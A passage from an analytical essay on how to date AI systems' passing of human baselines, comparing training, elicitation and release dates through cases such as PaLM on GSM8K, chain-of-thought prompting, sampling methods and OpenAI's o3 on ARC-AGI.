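where T is the traversal time by training date. If Google announced PaLM as soon as it had finished training, T is four months. If it took three months to test the model and write up the results, T is seven. If it waited seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, T is 11 months and the choice between training and elicitation dates makes no difference at all. The largest uncertainty in this case therefore comes from one unpublished date at a single company.

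The four-month minimum holds only if the August 2022 weights are the earliest that can pass 90%. If a better method got code-davinci-002 past 90%, the upper training date would move back to the spring of 2022 or earlier, and T could fall to zero. That model's best score in Li and colleagues' tests was 82.3%, using a trained judge of reasoning chains and their steps, so it would have to gain nearly eight points.

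### Which model counts as released?

PaLM's release date depends on what counts as a release. Google announced the model in April 2022 but began to open PaLM models to outside developers only about a year later, around when OpenAI released GPT-4. If PaLM alone set the lower mark, the traversal time would be 11 months from the announcement but about zero by release date. The version Google first offered was apparently smaller, so the 540-billion-weight model that beat the children may never have been released in the strict sense.

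The zero is misleading because the first AI system to pass the baseline sets the crossing date, whichever company made it. Researchers outside OpenAI were using code-davinci-002 by May 2022, and Li and colleagues showed in June that it could beat the children. By release date, the traversal therefore took at least nine months, and Google's caution with PaLM does not affect the result.

If code-davinci-002 had not existed, though, the zero would have been correct as a measure of public access, because the public would have got its first model better than these children and its first model above 90% at about the same time. It still would not have measured how fast the developers had improved their models.

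### Moving the marks

The children's score is very uncertain, but any baseline from about 58% to 74% gives the same elicitation date, April 2022, because voting among PaLM's answers raised the best published score from the high fifties to 74.4% in one jump. If a larger sample of children had averaged 70%, for example, the date would be the same.

A lower average for the children would change the dates more. If it were 52%, OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier would already have passed them in October 2021, and going from the children's average to 90% would have taken 17 months by published scores instead of 11. The training date would move to when OpenAI finished fine-tuning that system, but not to 2020, because the original weights could not reach that score without the extra training.

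The choice of upper mark matters at least as much. If it were 95% instead of 90%, GPT-4's launch score would have fallen short, and the crossing would date from a later result. If it were 80%, Li and colleagues' score of 82.3% would have passed it on 6 June 2022, two months after PaLM passed the children. Measured by training date, the climb from 60% to 80% might have taken no time, because code-davinci-002 could pass both marks and may have finished training before PaLM.

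In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend for fine-tuned models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of the problems. They called this a naive extrapolation, and it covered only models that give a single answer after fine-tuning, without the verifier they proposed as a better method. Six months later, PaLM came within six points of 80% with about three times as many weights as GPT-3. Part of the gain came from better weights and part from better ways of using them, which the forecast had held fixed.

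## When was step-by-step prompting discovered, and did the delay matter?

Players of a text adventure game were getting GPT-3 to do arithmetic step by step in July 2020, 21 months before PaLM passed the schoolchildren. The published scores suggest that this method alone would not have let AI pass them much sooner, because the models of 2020 made too many mistakes.

### From a game to a measured method

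The essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, credits the discovery of step-by-step prompting to players of AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3. In AI Dungeon, a language model continues the story after each thing the player types, and one setting used GPT-3. GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when users asked it directly. It could get the right answer if a player started a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several threads about this from the message board 4chan, and two tweets from 17 July 2020. Gwern gives no scores from that time, so it is hard to know how often the trick worked, and players were probably keener to post striking successes than failures.

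That summer Zach Robertson, whom Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities* describes as a young computer enthusiast, got GPT-3 to add a list of numbers in stages. One session of the game picked out the next number and another kept the running total, while Robertson carried results between them. A full run needed two retries, and GPT-3 struggled with larger sums. Another user who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled answer.

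At least one person measured how GPT-3 did with this kind of prompting in 2020, though not on math. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell when a word changes meaning between two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own tests, at a time when the best systems scored 85%. A developer then reported that GPT-3 could do the task if the prompt included a step for thinking it through, in a post on what the project's description on Ecosyste.ms calls "an obscure wiki." The post is apparently the 2020 note by Matt Brockman that Gwern's directory lists with a score of 69%. Brockman later tested every available version of GPT-3's largest model in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* (2023). He found that even the original could score at least 60%, so the 2020 weights already had an ability that OpenAI's tests had missed.

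Models had also been trained to write out their reasoning. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2019 that fine-tuned a model to do this, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to write out math solutions by October 2021. The following month, Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which measured how much a model gained from a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. Kojima and colleagues also class this work as fine-tuning, and note that prompting alone did worse on its tasks. Most of the evidence in *Show Your Work* is therefore about post-training rather than elicitation.

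In January 2022, Wei and colleagues got a model to write out its steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, and measured the gains on several kinds of problem. That May, Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples weren't necessary. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer should begin. They then fed the question and the model's reasoning back to it, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number they could mark.

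"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested different openings on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Some of the results follow.

| Opening of the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, with no request for reasoning | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
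| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The opening about splitting the problem into steps comes from a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell, who showed it working on a simple arithmetic problem but did not measure how often it worked. A prompt that more than quadrupled a 2022 model's score had therefore already been published in 2021. Kojima and colleagues give no human score for MultiArith, so even the 78.7% doesn't show that AI had passed a human baseline.

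### Noticing, measuring and crossing

Discovering a prompting method, measuring it in a paper and passing a human baseline are separate events. For step-by-step prompting, AI passed the children's score of 60% before Kojima and colleagues published their measurements. The table gives the GSM8K scores for each event.

| Date | What happened | Main model | GSM8K score from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
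| July 2020 | Game players notice the trick | GPT-3 | none, as GSM8K did not exist |
| November 2021 | The scratchpad paper measures written steps, mostly with fine-tuning | a model fine-tuned for the tasks | none |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues measure the effect of worked examples | LaMDA | 14.8%, or 19.5% with a calculator |
| April 2022 | Wang and colleagues add a vote | PaLM | 74.4% |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues measure the effect of one sentence | text-davinci-002 | 40.7% |

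Only the April 2022 result shows when a model passed the human baseline. The players' discovery came 15 months before OpenAI published GSM8K, and Kojima and colleagues' paper came a month after the April result. The date of the method's discovery also depends on how narrowly one defines the method. People were getting models to write out their steps by July 2020 at the latest, but doing so with a set of worked examples is usually dated to January 2022, and doing so with one all-purpose sentence to May 2022.

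A laboratory may also use a method privately before anyone publishes it. One AI safety researcher recalled in 2023 that people inside the labs had discussed written reasoning many times before it became popular. That seems likely, because OpenAI was already training models to write out solutions. But those discussions would not count as a crossing either. If a lab had privately scored above 60% before April 2022, AI would have passed the children earlier than anyone outside the lab knew. The elicitation date would not change, because it is the date of the first public score.

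### Was the trick late, or were the models not ready?

Chain of thought can be seen as an ability that lay unnoticed in GPT-3. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak points out that Wei and colleagues' paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that a model already in public use was much more capable than people had thought. Matuschak takes this as a sign that developers may not be able to measure reliably what a model can do before they release it.

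The Word in Context result supports this view of GPT-3, and Kojima and colleagues report that asking for steps greatly improved the scores of the original GPT-3 as well as newer models. But the original GPT-3 started from a very low score, so even a big improvement could leave it with a low one. Worked examples are a stronger prompt than the single sentence, at least for text-davinci-002, which solved 48.7% of GSM8K's problems with eight examples and 40.7% with the sentence. Even with worked examples, the original GPT-3 solved only 8.7% in Li and colleagues' tests, or 18.9% with a vote among several answers. Asking for steps helped, but most of the gap between GPT-3's score and the children's remained.

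PaLM needed much less help. The single sentence raised its GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, and adding a majority vote over several answers raised it to 70.1%. PaLM could therefore have passed the children's score without Wei and colleagues' worked examples, as long as someone asked it for steps and took the vote.

Gwern offers a simple model that helps to explain the difference. Suppose a language model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the final answer. It then solves a problem with n steps with probability

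p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

A model that gets 90% of steps right solves 59% of five-step problems, and one that gets 99% right solves 95%. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, the original GPT-3's score of 8.7% would correspond to getting about 54% of steps right, and PaLM's 56.9% to about 87%. PaLM would then be 1.6 times as reliable at each step, which over four steps makes its score 6.5 times as high. These figures are rough, because real problems vary in length and some steps are harder than others, but they show how step-by-step prompting could help one model only a little and a moderately better one a great deal.

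The dates fit this explanation. Kojima and colleagues note that text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on data from as late as June 2021, so OpenAI must have finished training it at least 11 months after the players discovered step-by-step prompting. Even then, the model fell just short of the children's score in tests by Li and colleagues, scoring 58.2% with worked examples and a vote among its answers.

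### Did the slow spread hold AI back?

AI safety researchers argued about this history in 2023, as part of a disagreement over whether they should try to bring out everything existing models can do. Those in favour thought this would prevent unpleasant surprises later, such as somebody finding a trick that suddenly made powerful models more capable. Critics replied that finding such tricks itself speeds up AI, and gave chain of thought as an example.

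According to the critics, step-by-step prompting took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. Once it was public, developers trained their models to use it, and the models became significantly more capable. The critics concluded that the delay had drastically slowed progress, and that the benefits of an earlier discovery would have compounded because better results would have attracted more attention and investment.

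An opponent answered that chain of thought became popular around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to use it. The opponent argued that writing out the steps is obvious to try on math problems, and that the labs did not need gamers to suggest it. The delay therefore had almost no effect on how soon more advanced AI would arrive, and any effect came from delayed investment.

The opponent seems to be mostly right about grade-school math. The gap between the players' discovery and Wei and colleagues' paper was 18 months, not "a few years". More importantly, even if every lab had used step-by-step prompting from July 2020, the original GPT-3 would still have fallen far short of 60%, so AI could not have passed the children until somebody finished training a better model. PaLM and code-davinci-002 are the earliest models known to pass with prompting and a vote. For these models,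 an earlier discovery could have saved at most the time between the end of their training and their first passing scores. That may have been weeks or many months, but there is no reason to think it was close to the full 21 months.

The critics' best reply is that people who had known about the trick earlier might have trained models differently. OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3, with its verifier, reached 55% in October 2021 using weights descended from the 2020 model. If OpenAI had started that project a year earlier, the children might have lost their lead sooner. Gwern also supports the critics here, writing that by 2023 training models on written reasoning had become standard and had produced large gains. But researchers had been training models to write out their reasoning since 2019, so it's doubtful that not knowing about AI Dungeon held them up. OpenAI also needed thousands of problems with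 written solutions, which a prompt would not have supplied.

The argument from compounding is weaker than it sounds. Suppose AI's ability C grows exponentially at a rate k from a starting level C₀, and a trick multiplies it by f whenever somebody discovers it. From then on, ability at time t is

C(t) = f × C₀eᵏᵗ.

The date of the discovery does not appear in the formula. If people find the method in 2022 instead of 2020, ability is lower between those years, but every milestone after 2022 still arrives on the same day. An earlier discovery would bring those milestones forward only if it had some further effect, such as attracting money that makes k larger.

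The result would be different if the trick added a fixed amount of ability, because ability added early would itself grow. But with PaLM, worked examples raised only the larger models' GSM8K scores, and raised the largest model's score the most. Percentages on one test don't measure general ability, but that pattern looks much more like a multiplier than a fixed addition. If anything, the formula favors the critics too much, because it assumes the trick would have helped the weak models of 2020 by as large a factor as the strong ones of 2022.

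The remaining question is whether the delay reduced investment, which both sides thought could matter. Benchmark scores can't settle this. Investors seem unlikely to have rushed to fund a model because it could solve 19% of a set of school math problems instead of even fewer. Step-by-step prompting's results on other tasks might have impressed them more, so the delay may have cost AI developers some money. But the critics' evidence is much too weak to show that it drastically slowed progress.

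## How can we tell that trained weights already held an ability?

To say that PaLM passed the schoolchildren when its training ended is to claim that its weights would have scored above 60% that day under some method, even one nobody had thought of yet. A single sound success proves this, because using a model doesn't change its weights. The voting method that worked in April 2022 would have worked just as well on the day training ended. Failures are much weaker evidence that the ability was missing, since there is always another prompt to try.

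Getting a model past a baseline with some method doesn't always show that its trained weights already held the ability. For example, a prompt that listed the test's answers would get almost any model past almost any baseline. Dating a crossing by training therefore requires deciding which successes show an ability.

### When does a success show an ability?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a model with its weights and network architecture. They treat everything else, including the prompt and the sampling method, as background conditions. A bad prompt can hide an ability that the weights still have, just as bad light can hide a forgery from an expert on vases who still has the skill to spot it.

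Harding and Sharadin say a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. They add this condition because they think reliable success alone can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. A model that had memorised the test would also score well. An evaluator can check whether a model is trying by changing the question. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should change, and if "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34", it should stay the same. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first check. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and measures how often the rest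 are right.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two explanations that predict the same outputs, and that it is unclear how much an evaluator must reword a problem to rule out memorisation. They also acknowledge a difficulty with a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It would seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Their possible fix is to count only actions the model has a realistic chance of taking.

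For dating a crossing, the bigger problem is that their account excludes questions the model doesn't attempt. A model that tries 50 problems out of 100 and gets 45 right has succeeded on 90% of its attempts, but its test score is 45%. A child gets no credit for questions left blank, so the model's whole test score has to beat the baseline. "Trying" is most useful for excluding flukes and cheating.

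### A right answer somewhere among 256

A small model can look much better than children at grade-school math if it gets enough attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, had a version of Meta's Llama-2 7B answer each GSM8K problem 256 times. At least one answer was right for 97.7% of the problems, higher than GPT-4's 92%, but only 48.2% of all the answers were right. On the harder MATH benchmark, the figures were 72.0% and 7.9%.

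The team concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability and mainly lacked consistency. Even so, the 97.7% doesn't count as passing the human baseline, because picking out the right answer among 256 takes the answer key. A child would also score very well if a problem counted as solved whenever any of 256 answers was right.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right is extremely generous. If a model had a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 independent attempts would include a right answer 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. On a test with four options per question, such as GPQA, 16 blind guesses would include the right option 99% of the time.

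A majority vote needs no answer key, but it can give a very different result. Suppose people average 60 on a test of 100 problems. On 40 of them, a model gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each of the other 60 contains a trap, and the model gives the same wrong answer half the time, the right answer 5% of the time and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. If the model answers every problem 100 times, its expected scores are as follows.

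| How the test is scored | 40 easier problems | 60 problems with a trap | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Any right answer among 100 | 40 | almost 60 | almost 100 |

The model beats people by about 40 points if any right answer counts, but loses to them by 20 points if it has to submit the answer that wins a vote among its attempts. More attempts wouldn't raise the voting score. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as attempts increase, this score settles at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right.

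The gap is smaller in practice but still big enough to change a date. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open models 16 attempts at each of 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. If the human baseline were 80%, the models would pass it by the second measure but not the first.

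For some tasks, a checker can identify a good answer without an answer key. A proof assistant can confirm a proof, and a programmer can run code against tests. Generating many attempts and using such a checker to choose among them is a legitimate scaffold, provided that the checker isn't also the grader. If the hidden tests that score a program are also used to select it, they serve as an answer key.

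### Did later training add the ability or make it reliable?

Giving a model many attempts at a problem can help show when it acquired the parts of an ability, although it can't show when the model passed a human baseline. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have only been pre-trained, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

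The further-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its further-trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did let it solve problems that had been out of reach.

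Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues checked a base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar on 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong with its single most likely answer but its trained version solved. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though a single random attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

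Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a base model and its trained version each had 256 attempts at problems from five competition sets. On average, 6.3% of the problems were solved only by the base model and 5.4% only by the trained version. Three of the sets come from a contest with 30 problems a year, so a few lucky attempts could shift these figures noticeably. Still, they don't support the idea that a base model can already solve everything its trained version can.

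This dispute has limited bearing on the date of a crossing. Even if reinforcement learning adds only reliability, a base model that solves each problem once in 100 attempts would still fail a human test, because the score depends on reliability. Unless somebody finds a way to get the right answers from the base model without an answer key, the training date is that of the weights after reinforcement learning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the model's probability of success reaches a set minimum.

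### Better answers without a key

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got more right answers out of base models without an answer key. A language model assigns a probability to every possible complete solution. Their method raises those probabilities to the fourth power, which favours likely solutions much more strongly than ordinary sampling does. If one solution is twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely.

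Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the model's choice of each piece of text separately. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice between the openings, which have total probabilities of 40% and 60%. If these are raised to the fourth power, B is favoured by about five to one. Karan and Du's method instead raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so A is favoured by about five to one. That can help when an opening looks promising only because it leads to many solutions that are each unlikely.

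Nobody can list every possible solution, so the method works by repeated rewriting. The model writes a stretch of text, then the program picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program keeps the old or the new version, depending mainly on how probable each is as a whole. It repeats this ten times per stretch and submits one final answer.

Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The results were as follows.

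| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning without changing the weights, though it generated about nine times as much text. But the low temperature alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain, so much of the model's apparent weakness came from an unsuitable setting.

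Later results are mixed. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, got 75.8% from the same model with a faster version of the method. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original method on a different base model, Qwen3-4B, and on harder contest problems. The method scored 13.75% on one problem set and 10.00% on another, compared with 13.33% and 11.11% for always taking the most likely next piece of text. It also made the model more likely to ramble without giving a final answer. The method may work only when the model already assigns fairly high probability to good solutions.

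In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) retested Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, by fixing only the first two tokens of its answers. When they made each answer begin with a full stop and blank line, followed by the word "Okay", its score on the 500 MATH problems rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. A different opening raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

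The team chose each opening without using an answer key or the test problems. They tried 20 likely openings on 30 training problems, sampled 16 answers per problem for each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. The result is unusually good evidence about the base weights because anyone with the model could have done the same on the day its training ended.

"Okay" worked because of what the model had seen in training. It opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning in the data for one stage. Wang, Dravid and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier point. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data. The best opening therefore depends on the model's weights. This is another reason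 to treat a failed retest as weak evidence, since a prompt that works on new models may be the wrong one for an old model.

None of these gains changes whether a model passes a known human baseline. The two human scores on MATH are 40% and 90%, and all the Qwen and Olmo scores above on MATH problems fall between them, except those of the models retrained for the "chicken" experiment. But if there had been a 70% baseline, the base Olmo model would have failed it when asked plainly and passed it when supplied with two pieces of text.

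### How a retest can go wrong

Training data may contain the test questions, so a better prompt may only be helping the model recall the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect questions. MATH came out in 2021, years before developers trained the Qwen and Olmo models, so those models could have memorised its answers too. The best check is to test the model on new problems of the same kind. This is easier with old weights, because any problem written after their training ended can't have been in the training data. GPT-3's training data in 2020, for example, couldn't have included the GSM8K problems, which weren't public until 2021.

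Choosing a prompt by its score on the test can also make a model appear to pass the human baseline when it hasn't. Suppose a model's true score is 58%, the human baseline is 60%, and the test has 500 problems. With any one prompt, the model has about an 18% chance of scoring above 60% by luck. If a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores above 60% is 98%. Real prompts tend to succeed on the same problems, so the actual chance is lower, but it rises with every prompt tried. Karan and Du report that the fourth power worked best on the same MATH problems they used for their main result. This probably did little harm, because the scores were fairly stable for any power from two upwards. Wang, Dravid and colleagues avoided the risk by choosing the opening on a separate set of problems.

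Worked solutions in a prompt might teach the model an ability rather than bring out one it already had, so Yue and colleagues left them out of their tests. Harding and Sharadin see such examples mainly as a way to get the model to attempt the right task. That seems right for eight short sums about things like parked cars, which contain far less arithmetic than a model's training text, but it would be much less convincing for a prompt that contained a whole textbook. PaLM's crossing doesn't depend on which view is right, because PaLM also beat the children without worked examples, using one general sentence in the prompt and a vote among its answers.

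These three mistakes make a training date too early by wrongly crediting old weights with the ability. Losing access to a model can make the date too late. If a company withdraws a closed model before anyone tries a better prompt, outsiders can't show that its weights would have passed, and the training date stays with a later model. Even while a closed model is available, outsiders may not be testing the weights alone. Harding and Sharadin point out that companies often add hidden instructions and filters, which can lower a score, or raise it when the product calls on other software. The developer could settle many of these questions by keeping old weights and retesting them.

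### Which day did training finish?

Developers usually train a model in stages. They may pre-train it, continue training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, fine-tune it, and keep updating it after launch. Each stage produces different weights, so the training date is the date of the earliest version that someone has shown to be able to pass the human baseline.

Suppose a developer finishes pre-training a model like Olmo in March, the stage with reasoning examples in May, and reinforcement learning in August. People score 70% on the test. With a plain prompt, the May version scores 42% and the August version 75%, so the training date appears to be in August. Then somebody finds that starting the response with "Okay" raises the May version's score to 78%, and the date moves to May. It might move again, to March, since Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that this opening already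 helped Olmo before the stage with reasoning examples. But the March version might still score below 70%, so the date stays in May until somebody shows that the March weights can reach that score.

Llama-2 7B shows why the stages need separate dates. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 7,500 math problems before it produced at least one right answer for 97.7% of GSM8K problems. In Meta's test, reported in *Llama 2* (2023), the base model scored 14.6%. When Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 960,000 problems that GPT-4 Turbo had written, it solved 82.6% with a single answer, well above the children's score. That pass should be dated to the day this fine-tuning ended. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model. They accept that success after a very small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the old one, but 960,000 problems with solutions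 from a stronger model is not a small amount.

If a developer saves a copy of the weights in April and continues training until June, the saved copy counts as finished in April because its weights didn't change after that. An update after launch is also a new version, so a good score from the updated model in December can't be credited to the weights that users had in June. If the tester doesn't know which version produced the score, the test date is only the latest possible training date.

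The choice of stage could also affect the main case. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 further between August 2022 and its release in March 2023, and the August weights couldn't have reached 90%, the training date for the 90% mark would be later than August. The minimum time from the children's 60% to 90%, measured by training date, would then rise from four months to as much as 11.

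## What does a release date record?

A release date records when a developer let other people use a model. By then the developer may have had the model for months, and some models that set records are never released. Most charts of AI progress still use release dates, because developers have to announce when a product is available but don't have to disclose when training ended.

### Five events that people call a release

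One model can have several "release dates", because people use the word for at least five events:

- Announcement: the developer describes the model, often with test scores, but outsiders can't use it yet. Google did this with PaLM in April 2022.
- Limited preview: the developer lets a few chosen outsiders try the model.
- Paid access: anyone who pays can use it.
- General access: anyone can use it, perhaps with limits on how much.
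- Published weights: anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers.

Different kinds of release can happen on the same day. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 available to all its users and gave paying subscribers more use of it, but only Pro subscribers got GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). If GPT-5 pro had passed a human baseline that the ordinary version missed, most people who had "GPT-5" that day would still not have had a model that could pass.

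Published weights have an advantage for dating because people can keep testing them with new prompts after the company withdraws the model.

A model's release date is the day the first customers or members of the public can use it. Invited testers don't count, because they usually try the model on the developer's terms and can't use it for their own work.

### How trend charts date a model

Public dates are much easier to find than training dates. Epoch AI's database has a publication date for 3,718 of its 3,731 models, but a training time for only 558. The training time is how long the training took, not the day it ended.

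If Epoch AI knows only the month of publication, it enters the 15th as the publication date, which can be up to 16 days off. Models that it classes as "unreleased" can also have a publication date.

Release dates also affect which models appear on a chart. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. Suppose a model would have ranked fourth when its training ended, but rivals released two larger models before it came out. It would then rank sixth and be left off a chart of frontier models.

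For METR's chart of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues dated each model by its announcement. That rule is easy to apply, but the announcement is the first of the five events, and outsiders may not have been able to use the model yet. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, lists GPT-3.5 under 15 March 2022. Kwa and colleagues count code-davinci-002 as part of GPT-3.5. If outsiders could use code-davinci-002 that day, AI took about 12 months by release date to go from the schoolchildren's score to 90% on grade-school math, rather than the minimum of nine.

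The scores on METR's chart were produced much later than the dates at which they are plotted. Kwa and colleagues ran most models, from a stand-in for GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in the same scaffold, which let a model run Python code and Bash commands, showed it the results and asked for the next command. They gave o1-preview and o1 other scaffolds because those models seemed to struggle with the tools. GPT-3's point on the chart is at May 2020, but all the scaffolds drew on ReAct, a way of alternating reasoning with actions for which Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 paper.

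This makes little difference for GPT-3. Its stand-in scored zero on all the longer tasks, even with the scaffold, so GPT-3's time horizon depends on short tasks that needed only a simple prompt. This could matter more for the first GPT-4, which the chart places in March 2023. Nobody could have obtained GPT-4's score on these tasks that month, because Kwa and colleagues hadn't yet assembled the test.

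METR's chart is therefore closer to a chart of training dates than its labels suggest. Each score estimates what the weights could do with tools that METR chose later, and each point falls after training by however long the developer waited to announce the model. The chart is a reasonable way to measure how fast models improve, provided that wait stays about the same, but it is a poor guide to what a user could have done with a model on the day it was announced.

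METR has since started trying each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picking a scaffold that suits it. If recent models get better-fitting scaffolds than older ones did, some of the apparent progress in the trend comes from the scaffolds rather than the models.

METR can publish its results weeks after a model is announced. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's models, dates Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview to 7 April. METR added them to its page on 20 February and 8 May, 15 and 31 days later. These delays don't distort the trend, because METR plots models by announcement date. But METR labels the Mythos Preview entry "early", which suggests that it tested a version from before the announcement. Mythos Preview was the last model added to the chart, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

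### The o3 that passed and the o3 that people got

A release date can be a badly misleading record of when an AI passed a human baseline if the developer changes the model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with o3. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of reasoning puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, tested an early version of o3 at OpenAI's invitation and announced the results in December 2024. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the foundation tested it again. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

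| Version | Setting | Score | Could the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 75.7% | No |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 87.5% | No |
| o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% | Yes |
| o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% | Yes |

Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the human baseline at 85%, based on people who had solved the benchmark's evaluation set. o3-preview passed that baseline only in the high setting, which used 172 times as much computing power as the low one. Its margin was 2.5 percentage points, less than the standard error of its score, which is about 3.3 points with 100 puzzles.

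The lower scores in April don't mean that o3-preview had been unable to pass, because OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model. The public version could handle images, which the preview couldn't, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but hadn't trained the public version directly on the puzzles. The public version also couldn't use as much computing power per puzzle. Any of these differences might explain part of the drop, and the scores alone don't show how much each one contributed.

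The first published passing score dates from December 2024, and the training date is no later than that. The release date for the crossing is harder to determine. The o3 model released on 16 April 2025 scored 32 points below the baseline in its medium setting, so that can't be the date. ARC Prize counted seven missing answers out of 100 as wrong, but even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%. ARC Prize wrote on 22 April that this was the strongest publicly available model it had tested, so the first released model to pass the baseline probably came out after that day, at least four months after the announced score. o3-preview has no release date, because OpenAI released a different model under the name o3.

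In April, o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, returned answers for only 29 of the 100 puzzles in its high setting. It scored 89% on those, which is above the human baseline and could suggest an earlier date. If the missing answers count as wrong, as they would for a person, it scored about 26%. The puzzles it answered first also tended to be easier, so ARC Prize warned against using these figures and left them off its leaderboard.

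### How long do developers hold models back?

GPT-4's seven-month gap is a useful reference point, but the length of such a gap depends on which stage of training one counts from. Developers can release several models in a row whose improvement comes mostly from post-training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own measure of pre-training shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

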